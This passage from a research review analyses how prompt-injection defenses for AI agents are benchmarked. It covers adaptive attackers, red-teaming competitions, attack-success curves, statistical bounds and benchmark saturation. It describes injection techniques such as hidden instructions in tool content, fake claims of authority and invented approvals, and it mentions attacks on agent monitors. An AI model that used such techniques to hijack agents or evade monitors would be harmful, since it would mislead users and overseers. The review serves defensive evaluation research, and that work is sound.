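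Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy from the automated attacker that was completely new to the literature or the internet. A larger fixed suite of known strategies might therefore have caught some of these failures, as the disguised texts did in the audit of the Sanitizer.

### An attacker built into the benchmark

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker more feedback than an outsider would usually see. In AutoDojo, the attacker learns only how often each text has succeeded. For each goal, a language model tries six times to write a better text, and the benchmark then uses the best one. The same text has to work for all the user tasks that lead the agent to read it, so the attacker can't tailor it to each request.

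Ma and colleagues ran this attacker against ten defenses and five models, using six task suites from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark called AgentDyn. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases:

| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in data | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
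| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard ties with CaMeL for first place when defenses are ranked by static attack success rate (ASR), but it falls to sixth under the adaptive attack. The rise in its ASR to 28.0% on one model is the most dramatic result in the study, though, and on the other four models its adaptive ASR was between 0.8% and 10.5%.

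Some of the gaps are negative because Ma and colleagues require the attacker to produce a new text, even if an existing one works better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the danger.

The four defenses in the last rows held up best. They limit what the agent may do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent's tool calls according to the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where the information in a tool call came from. Ma and several of the same colleagues developed ROPE. With CaMeL, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defense. Progent reduced utility only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE reduced it only to 43.3% there, with an adaptive ASR of 2.9%.

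Ma and colleagues also compared the three levels of task specification. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of those with some details left to outside content, and 54.2% of those where the user left the action itself to that content. The last figure comes from 24 cases built on four user tasks. Two of AgentDyn's three suites showed the same pattern, but the third, which covers everyday errands, did not. The groups also contain different tasks, so specification may not be the only cause. Still, AgentDojo has so few of the most open-ended tasks that its average could hide a serious weakness in handling them.

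### Public competitions

Competitions expose agents to more inventive attackers than any current benchmark does. The company Gray Swan runs the largest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its competition in March and April of that year, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario tested. The paper also reports that hidden instructions in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

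A later competition focused on hidden instructions and usually required that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

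The researchers then turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark and ran it on all the models. This offers an unusually direct comparison between a live ranking and a static one:

| Model | ASR in the competition | ASR on the fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5%, lowest | 2.5%, lowest |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5%, highest | 45% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | lower than Gemini's | 53%, highest |

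The same model was the most secure under the fixed attacks and in the competition, and the stronger model families were broadly the same, but the least secure model differed. The fixed attacks had higher success rates overall because each had already worked on at least one model.

The fixed ranking also depends on where the attacks came from. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus. A benchmark built mainly from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. This limits misuse, but a developer who tested a closed model on only the public set would probably record an ASR close to zero.

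Competition results have their own biases. Participants choose which models to attack, a few skilled people account for many of the successes, and an attack text that works on one model gets reused on others. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 43.7% of submissions on one Slack task succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it. This is probably because different people tried the two challenges, or the same people had learned from one before trying the other, rather than because Spotlighting helps attackers that much. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successes can also consist mostly of repeats.

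Comparing success rates between years is even harder. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition in October and November 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become substantially more robust since 2024, and that fewer people now have both the skill and the desire to attack them. Either change could explain a falling success rate.

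Red-teaming competitions seem most useful as an occasional check on benchmarks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them particularly for models that already resist known static attacks, for which a fixed suite has little left to measure.

### Whether a fixed suite can be adequate

Andy Zou, a co-founder of Gray Swan, thinks good results on static benchmarks can mislead. He points out in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that both the harmful behaviors and the attacks are fixed in advance, which gives developers a false sense of security. Nasr and colleagues similarly write that nobody should regard a defense as robust if its developers tested it only on static benchmarks.

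The benchmark's designers publish their attacks, and the developer builds a defense that stops them. The attacker moves last, looking for something the defense doesn't stop. Adding the attacker's latest text to the benchmark only restarts the process, because a defense could still pass by recognizing only the listed texts.

Fixed suites can support claims that don't involve an adaptive attacker, such as whether a weekly update has made an agent worse. Developers can easily run the same cases before and after each update, whereas nobody could organize a competition for each one. A jump in ASR from 2% to 20% is a clear warning. Although a low static ASR doesn't prove that an agent is secure, a high one is conclusive evidence of vulnerability, because an attacker who can choose texts could use the same ones. CAISI calls public evaluation frameworks an important foundation for security research,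 provided that researchers keep improving them.

A fixed suite can support a stronger claim if the wording of the attack makes no difference to the defense. Suppose that code outside the model blocks any payment to a payee the user didn't name. An attacker can keep rewriting the text, but the code never reads it. The remaining questions are whether the code has bugs, whether it covers every tool that can move money, and whether the rule itself is right. Designers can test much of this with a finite list of tool calls and arguments, and with the planted faults that a mutation score uses. They can submit the harmful calls directly, without finding an attack text that gets the model to make them.

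The AutoDojo results fit this reasoning. CaMeL's policies depend on where information came from, and its attack success rates under static and adaptive attacks differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of the five models. DRIFT also restricts the agent's actions, but it uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Its attack success rate more than doubled on all five models when the attacks were adaptive.

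Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defenses out of their experiments for nearly the same reason. These defenses plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted content, so the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the selected cases. The researchers suggest testing such defenses on tasks where the right actions do depend on that content. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL let through 5.0% of both static and adaptive attacks on the travel tasks, which suggests that its policies didn't cover everything the benchmark counts as harm. For example, a guarantee about payments doesn't prevent a misleading hotel recommendation.

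Zou's objection therefore seems decisive for defenses that work by recognizing malicious text, including models trained to ignore it. It is much weaker for defenses that restrict actions, as long as the security claim covers only what the restriction prevents. But the suite's results alone can't show which kind of defense is being tested. PIGuard and CaMeL both had a static ASR of 0.0% on GPT-4o-mini, and only examining how they work or running an adaptive attack would have distinguished them.

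### Attack success as a curve

A benchmark that generates its own attacks avoids the problem of frozen texts, but its result depends on how hard the attacker tries. A single ASR is then incomplete. If Tᵢ is the number of the first successful attempt in case i, the ASR for a budget of b attempts is

ASR(b) = number of cases with Tᵢ ≤ b / total number of cases

This can only stay level or rise as b increases. Several published results give points on such curves. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three points for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface as an agent. Ma and colleagues varied the number of iterations against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. Their ASR is the success rate of the best text found so far, which differs slightly from the formula.

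| System | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% (1 attempt) | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% (1 attempt) | not listed here | 78.6% (200) |
| GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard | 26.0% (2 iterations) | 28.0% (6) | 30.8% (12) |

The ASR at one number of attempts isn't enough to calculate the ASR at others. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would be 38% after 10 attempts, close to the measured figure, but 99% after 100. The real curve flattens because, as in CAISI's repeated attacks, some cases are much harder than others. In AutoDojo's tests of PIGuard, attacks on the banking and Slack tasks had stopped improving by the sixth iteration, but most of the successes on the travel tasks came later.

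Which of two defenses is better can also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose attacks on one defense succeed 2% of the time on the first attempt and 60% within 100 attempts, while attacks on another succeed 10% of the time on the first attempt and 15% within 100. The first defense is better against an attacker who can send only one email, but worse against one who can keep trying. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company might find that reduction worthwhile or the remaining risk unacceptable, depending on how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

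When a benchmark describes the attacker's budget, it should specify the number of attempts, which model writes the attacks, what feedback that model gets after each attempt, and whether it can start again from scratch. When Ma and colleagues showed their attacker which user tasks each text had worked on, its success rate on travel tasks with the PIGuard filter rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. But when they also gave it the reasons attempts had failed and PIGuard's internal scores, its overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker apparently concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer worked on the agent. More information should never hurt an ideal attacker, so this drop shows that the benchmark measures one particular attacker.

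Attackers also improve, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses, partly because its latest models had saturated common robustness tests. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on the newer Opus 4.8, also in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. These results would show that the newer model is less secure only if the attacker and tasks were the same. Designers could keep an old version of the attacker for comparisons over time and use the newest one to estimate current risk.

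### When a failed attack is evidence

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Opus 4.6. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using agents where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

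If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, or 0.05% for 6,000 attempts. An attacker with that success rate would still average five successes per 10,000 emails. More importantly, the limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind, and is almost no guide to how often a better method would succeed.

How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how often the search succeeds when a weakness exists. If that probability is s, a failure multiplies the odds that there is a weakness by 1 − s. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people had shown that all 29 combinations were breakable, and the automated search broke 69% of them. Suppose s is 69% and a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a case is breakable. After the search fails, the chance is still 24%. Repeating the search would lower it less than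 this formula suggests if the search keeps missing the same kinds of attack.

A flattened curve also doesn't show that no attacks are left to find. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people still broke everything it had missed.

The simplest check on a search is to run it with the same budget on the undefended agent. AutoDojo's attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini, so its 7.7% success rate against Progent is evidence that Progent helps. It succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so its near-zero results against every defense on that model show very little about the defenses.

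The choice of search method matters just as much. With the same number of runs, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks reached an ASR of only 5.7% against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini, while AutoDojo's attacker reached 33.4%. The stock text reached 12.6%. A developer who used only one of the earlier attacks could have truthfully reported that DataFilter withstood an adaptive attacker, with a lower ASR than on the static benchmark.

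Designers can estimate s more directly by planting faults in the defense and counting how many the search finds. A search that easily breaks the undefended agent might still miss a filter that ignores calendar entries, perhaps because it never places text there. If the search finds only half of the planted faults, its failure to break the intact defense is weak evidence that the defense is secure.

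## How many different attacks a large collection contains

A developer may report that a defense stopped hundreds of attacks, or an attacker may report that thousands worked, but most of the attacks in either total can be variations on a few techniques. These variations inflate the attack count just as redundant mutants inflate a mutation score.

### No successes in 949 cases

Suppose a defense stops every attack in AgentDojo's 949 cases. Its true ASR could still be above zero, because some attacks may have failed by luck. If the cases are independent and each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

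(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. For 949 independent cases, the limit is about 0.3%.

But those cases share only 35 attacker's goals, each of which appears in 16 to 40 of them. If a defense treats a goal the same way in every task, the suite contains only 35 separate results. The limit depends on what is really independent, as these illustrative calculations show:

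| What is independent | Number | 95% upper limit on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 949 | 0.3% |
| User tasks | 97 | 3% |
| Attacker's goals | 35 | 8% |
| Environments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack texts | 1 | 95% |

The last row applies to a defense that reacts only to the attack's wording, such as the hypothetical defense that deletes AgentDojo's own text.

The truth is usually somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as

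N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per goal, here about 27, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases with the same goal. A correlation of 0.1 leaves about 260 effective cases and a limit of 1.1%. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 67 and a limit of about 4%. A run with no successes can't reveal ρ, because every case has the same result.

Like the limit for the 6,000 failed attempts on the email assistant, these limits apply only to further attacks of the same kind. PIGuard stopped the stock attack in all 389 of Ma and colleagues' cases on GPT-4o-mini. That put the upper limit on the ASR at 0.8% if the cases were independent, and at 13% if only their 21 goals were. Adaptive attacks had an ASR of 28.0%, above both limits. Treating only the goals as independent was more cautious, but no limit calculated from one attack text could account for different texts.

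### A larger collection that trained a weaker agent

Developers also use successful attacks to train agents to resist them, and a larger collection can be less useful for that too. Zorz describes an experiment from November 2026 in which two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both versions with three attacks that neither had seen.

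| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working technique tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

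The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique. It gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique the tool hasn't found before, so rewording an old attack earns no bonus. After training with PIPETTE, agents resisted stock attacks on AgentDojo more than 99.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their texts over about 250 attempts broke up to 10% of the 40 test tasks. However, PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so these results don't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

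Forty tasks is also a very small sample. If the two retrained agents were equally vulnerable, Fisher's exact test gives a 5.3% chance of a gap at least this large in the same direction. The agreement between setups adds little evidence, because three or more of four coin tosses come up heads 31% of the time. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model, so 19 of 40 does not estimate how often the agent would fail in general.

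The two collections may differ in more than variety. A more direct test would draw two training sets of the same size from a single collection, one with many techniques and the other with few.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a second experiment that points the same way, from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Training a model on additional generated attacks, which clustered around two templates, raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The two experiments make it plausible that repetition limits what a model learns, but neither shows how many techniques a training set or a benchmark needs.

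### Counting techniques instead of attacks

Counting techniques requires a list of them. Damianakis and Psounis use their own, which has 34 techniques in six classes, divided into 132 narrower types. Their attack tool, AutoPI, can go through the whole list, writing an attack of each type for each case and revising those that fail. It can also skip the list and only revise AgentDojo's stock text. They compared both strategies with two tools trained to succeed as often as possible, using Qwen3.6-35B as the agent's model:

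| Attack tool | ASR on AgentDojo at equal cost | Techniques that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising the stock text | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, using the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Climbing the Hill had about twice the attack success rate of the list-based search but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A version of the list-based search without revisions covered 26 techniques with only 230 successes, while the other tools covered at most 22 with up to 788. The stock text on its own succeeded in 98 cases, but these count as one attack because the text was the same each time.

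A larger collection tends to include more techniques because of its size, as a larger test suite tends to kill more mutants. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared samples of 98 successes from each tool. The list-based search still covered the most techniques, but its lead was much smaller. It averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill.

This comparison favors AutoPI because the same list guides its search and determines its score. A language model labeled the attacks without knowing which tool wrote them. This prevents one kind of bias but doesn't make the list neutral. By a separate measure, based on how similar the texts are, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in cases that the stock text didn't break, but over all cases PIMiner's were equally varied or more so, depending on the model used to compare the texts. The evidence that Climbing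 the Hill's attacks are repetitive seems stronger than the evidence that AutoPI's are more varied than PIMiner's.

Defenses can also rank differently depending on whether one counts successful attacks or distinct kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests with ASPIRE, a system that counts each combination of harmful outcome, attack method and environment as one vulnerability. Of three defenses, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate the most, but it eliminated 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

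### The winning attacks at AgentBeats

A competition in March and April 2026 collected attacks from many independent attackers. The organizers' paper, *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), reports that teams submitted automated attackers and defenders, all using the model gpt-oss-20b. In each battle, the attacker had up to ten rounds to make the defender produce an unsafe result. The final stage had about 18,000 battles in 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen in advance.

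Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by the organizers, groups 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters by style of persuasion. Four clusters contain 664 of the attacks (46%), which won in 14 of the 21 scenarios. Attacks in one of these four invent an approval, which worked on both an expense clerk and an agent that orders industrial supplies. Each of the other six clusters comes mostly from a single scenario. If every attack belongs to a cluster, more than half of the collection is evidence mainly about six scenarios.

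Easy scenarios also contribute more successes. The organizers ran a baseline attacker against a baseline defender 50 times in each scenario. Seven scenarios had an ASR above 70%, five were between 22% and 48%, and nine were below 20%, including three with no successes. In these runs, the easiest third of the scenarios supplied at least 59% of the successful attacks. A benchmark that kept every success would give the most weight to the weaknesses that were easiest to find.

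The number of scenarios in a benchmark also doesn't show how many techniques it covers. In one scenario, where the agent sorted email, the winning attacks came from three clusters. A benchmark could run a thousand attacks in that scenario and still miss two of those clusters.

However, rewordings aren't always redundant. About 9% of the winning attacks had an almost identical counterpart that failed, sometimes differing by only one word. Some of these differences in outcome may be due to chance, but running both texts several times would show which are real. If many are, a suite needs several wordings of each technique as well as many techniques.

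Removing exact copies does little to solve the problem. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks after removing duplicates with MD5, a function that computes a short code from a text. Changing one character gives a different code, so a slightly reworded attack still counts as new. They also removed duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so the same text could be counted more than once if it worked in several combinations.

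### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Once someone has grouped the attacks, the rare groups indicate how much the collection is missing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that software testers face the same problem as ecologists, who catch a limited number of insects and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme applied a formula that, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, goes back to Alan Turing and I.J. Good's work on German naval codes:

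chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the total number of observations. If 30 techniques appear exactly once among 1,000 successful attacks, the next success has roughly a 3% chance of using a new technique.

This is because exactly 30 of the 1,000 attacks use a technique that none of the other 999 use. Each of those 30, or 3% of the collection, would have been the first to use its technique if it had come last. If every attack comes from the same source and the order is random, the next one should have about a 3% chance of using a new technique.

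Let pᵢ be the chance that a success uses technique i. The expected number of techniques seen exactly once in n successes is the sum of n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all techniques. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last of n successes uses a technique absent from the rest. We can therefore estimate this chance from the number of techniques seen once, without knowing how many techniques exist or how common each one is.

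Many techniques can remain undiscovered even when the chance of discovering a new one is low. Another formula that Böhme takes from ecology estimates the number of undiscovered techniques as about f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of techniques seen exactly twice. If 15 techniques appear exactly twice in the same collection, about 30 are still missing. An attacker needs only one of these, even though together they account for only 3% of successes.

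The estimate also depends on how the attacks are grouped into kinds. If every distinct text counts as its own kind and the collection has no duplicates, f₁ equals n and the estimated probability that the next success is new is 100%. If the attacks are grouped into ten broad clusters with at least two attacks each, f₁ and the estimate are both zero. Designers therefore need to choose the grouping before looking at the result and publish it with the percentage.

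This method can produce an estimate even when no attack succeeds. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the chance of seeing any new kind of behavior is an upper bound on the chance of finding an error, because an error would be new. A benchmark designer could group runs by their sequence of tool calls and by whether the attack succeeded. If 20 sequences each appear once in 1,000 safe runs, the estimated chance of a successful attack in the next run is at most about 2%. This bound is much looser than the 0.3% from the rule of three, but it can show that the agent is still behaving in new ways.

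### Attackers who search on purpose

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every attack is an independent draw from the same source. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts violates this assumption, because the chance of finding a particular technique changes during the search.

Böhme tested the formulas on AFL, a fuzzer that, like VeriGrey, builds on inputs that led to something new. The formulas mostly worked well, but they can underestimate how much remains to be found. For example, after a day of testing an image library, AFL had found about 5,100 paths through the program, and the formula for undiscovered kinds implies that about 110 remained. In the next six days, AFL found about 300 more.

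Böhme and Liyanage later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the standard risk estimates are systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn from feedback. A tester who stopped based on these estimates might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. One discovery can lead the fuzzer to others that were almost impossible to reach before, and testers can't predict this from the early results.

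An attacker can also shift the estimate in either direction even if the agent stays the same. If an attacker uses a few reliable techniques hundreds of times, no technique has exactly one success, so the estimate is zero. Dropping each technique as soon as it works produces only single successes, which makes the estimate 100% even if there is nothing left to find.

In the AutoPI experiments, one search stopped finding new techniques while others remained to be found. When the tool only revised AgentDojo's stock text, it found 20 techniques within its first 100 attempts per case and no more in the next 500. When it went through its list instead, it had found 24 techniques after 100 attempts and 31 after 529.

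One proposal for correcting this kind of bias is to wait before estimating until as many kinds have appeared exactly once as exactly twice, because feedback should no longer help the search much by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs for which the right answer is known. Even if the rule works for fuzzers, an attacker who chooses which techniques to repeat could easily make the two counts equal while many techniques remain undiscovered.

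Benchmark designers can avoid some of the bias by setting aside part of their budget for random sampling. They could have a model write attacks from a fixed set of instructions, without feedback about which ones work, and apply the Good–Turing formula only to the successes from that sample. The estimate would still cover only attacks that this model tends to write. The benchmark should also include any techniques that a separate adaptive search finds but the sample missed, however small the estimated chance of finding them was.

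## What the record of saturated benchmarks shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, if several defenses stop every attack in a benchmark, their attack success rates (ASRs) can't show which defense is best. Saturation is common in AI. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found high saturation in 29.

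### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, because better models might still get measurably different scores.

Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a benchmark with n items,

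SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, so R is the gap measured in standard errors. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high.

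The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, but the saturation index uses √n. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and dividing by n would make their standard errors tiny and their indices very low. With n, the index for Math-500 would be 0.14. Across all 60 benchmarks, the two versions rank saturation similarly (a correlation of 0.92) but put only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same category out of five. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on the formula, while the ordering of the benchmarks is more reliable.

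The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, because it treats the best score so far as the limit, whatever that score is. LiveBench, whose designers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Its scores have stagnated, but models may still be able to gain the remaining 21%.

### Age, size and secrecy

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that difference isn't statistically significant on its own.

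Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index gives lower values when there are more items. If Math-500 had four times as many problems and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.84. The formula isn't wrong to do this, since more items give a more precise comparison, but the relationship doesn't show that larger benchmarks are harder for models to master.

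A study of 60 benchmarks detected no benefit from keeping the test items private, but only four of the benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it is very weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

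AgentDojo gives a better reason to doubt that memorization explains saturation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that it was released in June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o therefore can't have memorized the stock attacks, yet it stopped all of them when used as a Sanitizer. A private copy of AgentDojo with the same style of attack text would probably have been just as easy.

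None of the 60 benchmarks tests resistance to prompt injection. The closest are AIR-Bench, which covers safety risks listed in regulations and company policies, and a version of τ-bench without planted attacks. The results therefore don't show whether security benchmarks saturate in the same way.

### The index near a limit

The five lowest ASRs that Bhagwatkar and colleagues list for AgentDojo with GPT-4o illustrate how the index works. They are 0% for the Sanitizer, 0% for the Sanitizer combined with a second filter, 0% for CaMeL, 0.47% for PromptArmor and 0.95% for MELON. If each defense's score is 1 − ASR, the best score is 100% and the fifth-best is 99.05%.

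A perfect score has an estimated standard error of zero, so the formula simplifies. If p is the fifth-lowest ASR and m is the effective number of cases, then

R² = m × p / (1 − p)

| Effective number of cases | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.10 | 0.99 | very high |
| 31 (√949, the default) | 0.54 | 0.74 | high |
| 949 (every case counts) | 3.0 | 0.0001 | very low |

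The same five results can make AgentDojo look almost completely saturated or not saturated at all. With all 949 cases, R² is roughly the number of attacks that beat the fifth defense, which is nine for MELON. One successful attack would lower the index to 0.37, even though one success in 949 cases could easily be luck. With the default, the index would stay above 0.7 even after ten successes, which is significantly different from none, statistically, if the cases are independent.

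The right effective number of cases depends on how similar the cases are. AgentDojo's 949 cases share 35 attacker goals, and using 35 as the effective number gives an index of 0.71. If results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 260 and the index is 0.08. Using the default is therefore close to treating only the goals as independent, but only by coincidence, because Akhtar and colleagues chose it for a different reason.

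These five scores have two further problems. They measure defenses added to one model, whereas Akhtar and colleagues compared models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also copied the published figures for CaMeL, PromptArmor and MELON because they could not fully reproduce the results. The other two scores come from versions of their own defense. If each family of defenses were counted only once, the tool filter would rank fifth, with an ASR of 6.84%, and the default index would fall to 0.10.

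The index is a poor guide here because the scores are so close to the limit. If a fourth and fifth defense also reached 0%, both the gap and its standard error would be zero. Akhtar and colleagues add a small number to the denominator in such cases, which makes the index 1. Yet five defenses with no recorded failures could have different true ASRs, and they can also differ in utility. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 53.6% of user tasks and the Sanitizer completed 74.1%, so AgentDojo could still separate them by utility.

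### How security benchmarks reached zero

Two newer suites extend the record. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) introduces CUA-Handcrafted, which tests agents that operate a web browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions. The figures for the other suites come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who used GPT-4o. "Near zero" here means an ASR below 1%.

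| Suite | ASR without a defense | Lowest ASR with a defense | Reached near zero | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (2024) | 57.7% | 0% | March 2025, with CaMeL | Stronger attacks beat the Sanitizer in 30.0% of Slack cases |
| InjecAgent (2024) | 8.3% | 0.3% | 2025, with the Sanitizer | Useless agents can look secure |
| Agent Security Bench (2024) | 68.8% | 16.3% | Not reached | Most successes with GPT-4o came from a fault in the benchmark |
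| τ-bench with added attacks (2025) | 56.1% | 0% | 2025, with the Sanitizer | No stronger attacks tried in the same study |
| CUA-Handcrafted (2026) | 0 of 140 attacks | not listed here | June 2026, at release | The same models fell to up to 100% of attacks on a coding benchmark |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks (2026) | not listed here | 8.5% in 15 attempts, GPT-6 Astra | Not reached | Too recent to say |

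The ASRs aren't comparable across rows because they measure different things. The Gray Swan figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

About nine months after AgentDojo's release, a defense achieved an ASR of zero on it. By 2026, many models resisted its stock attack without added defenses. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026), which studies attacks on the monitors that supervise agents, needed many examples of hijacked agents. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B because more recent frontier agents largely resist the stock attack. If researchers have to use older models for a benchmark's attack to succeed, the benchmark is close to exhausted, at least with the stock attack text.

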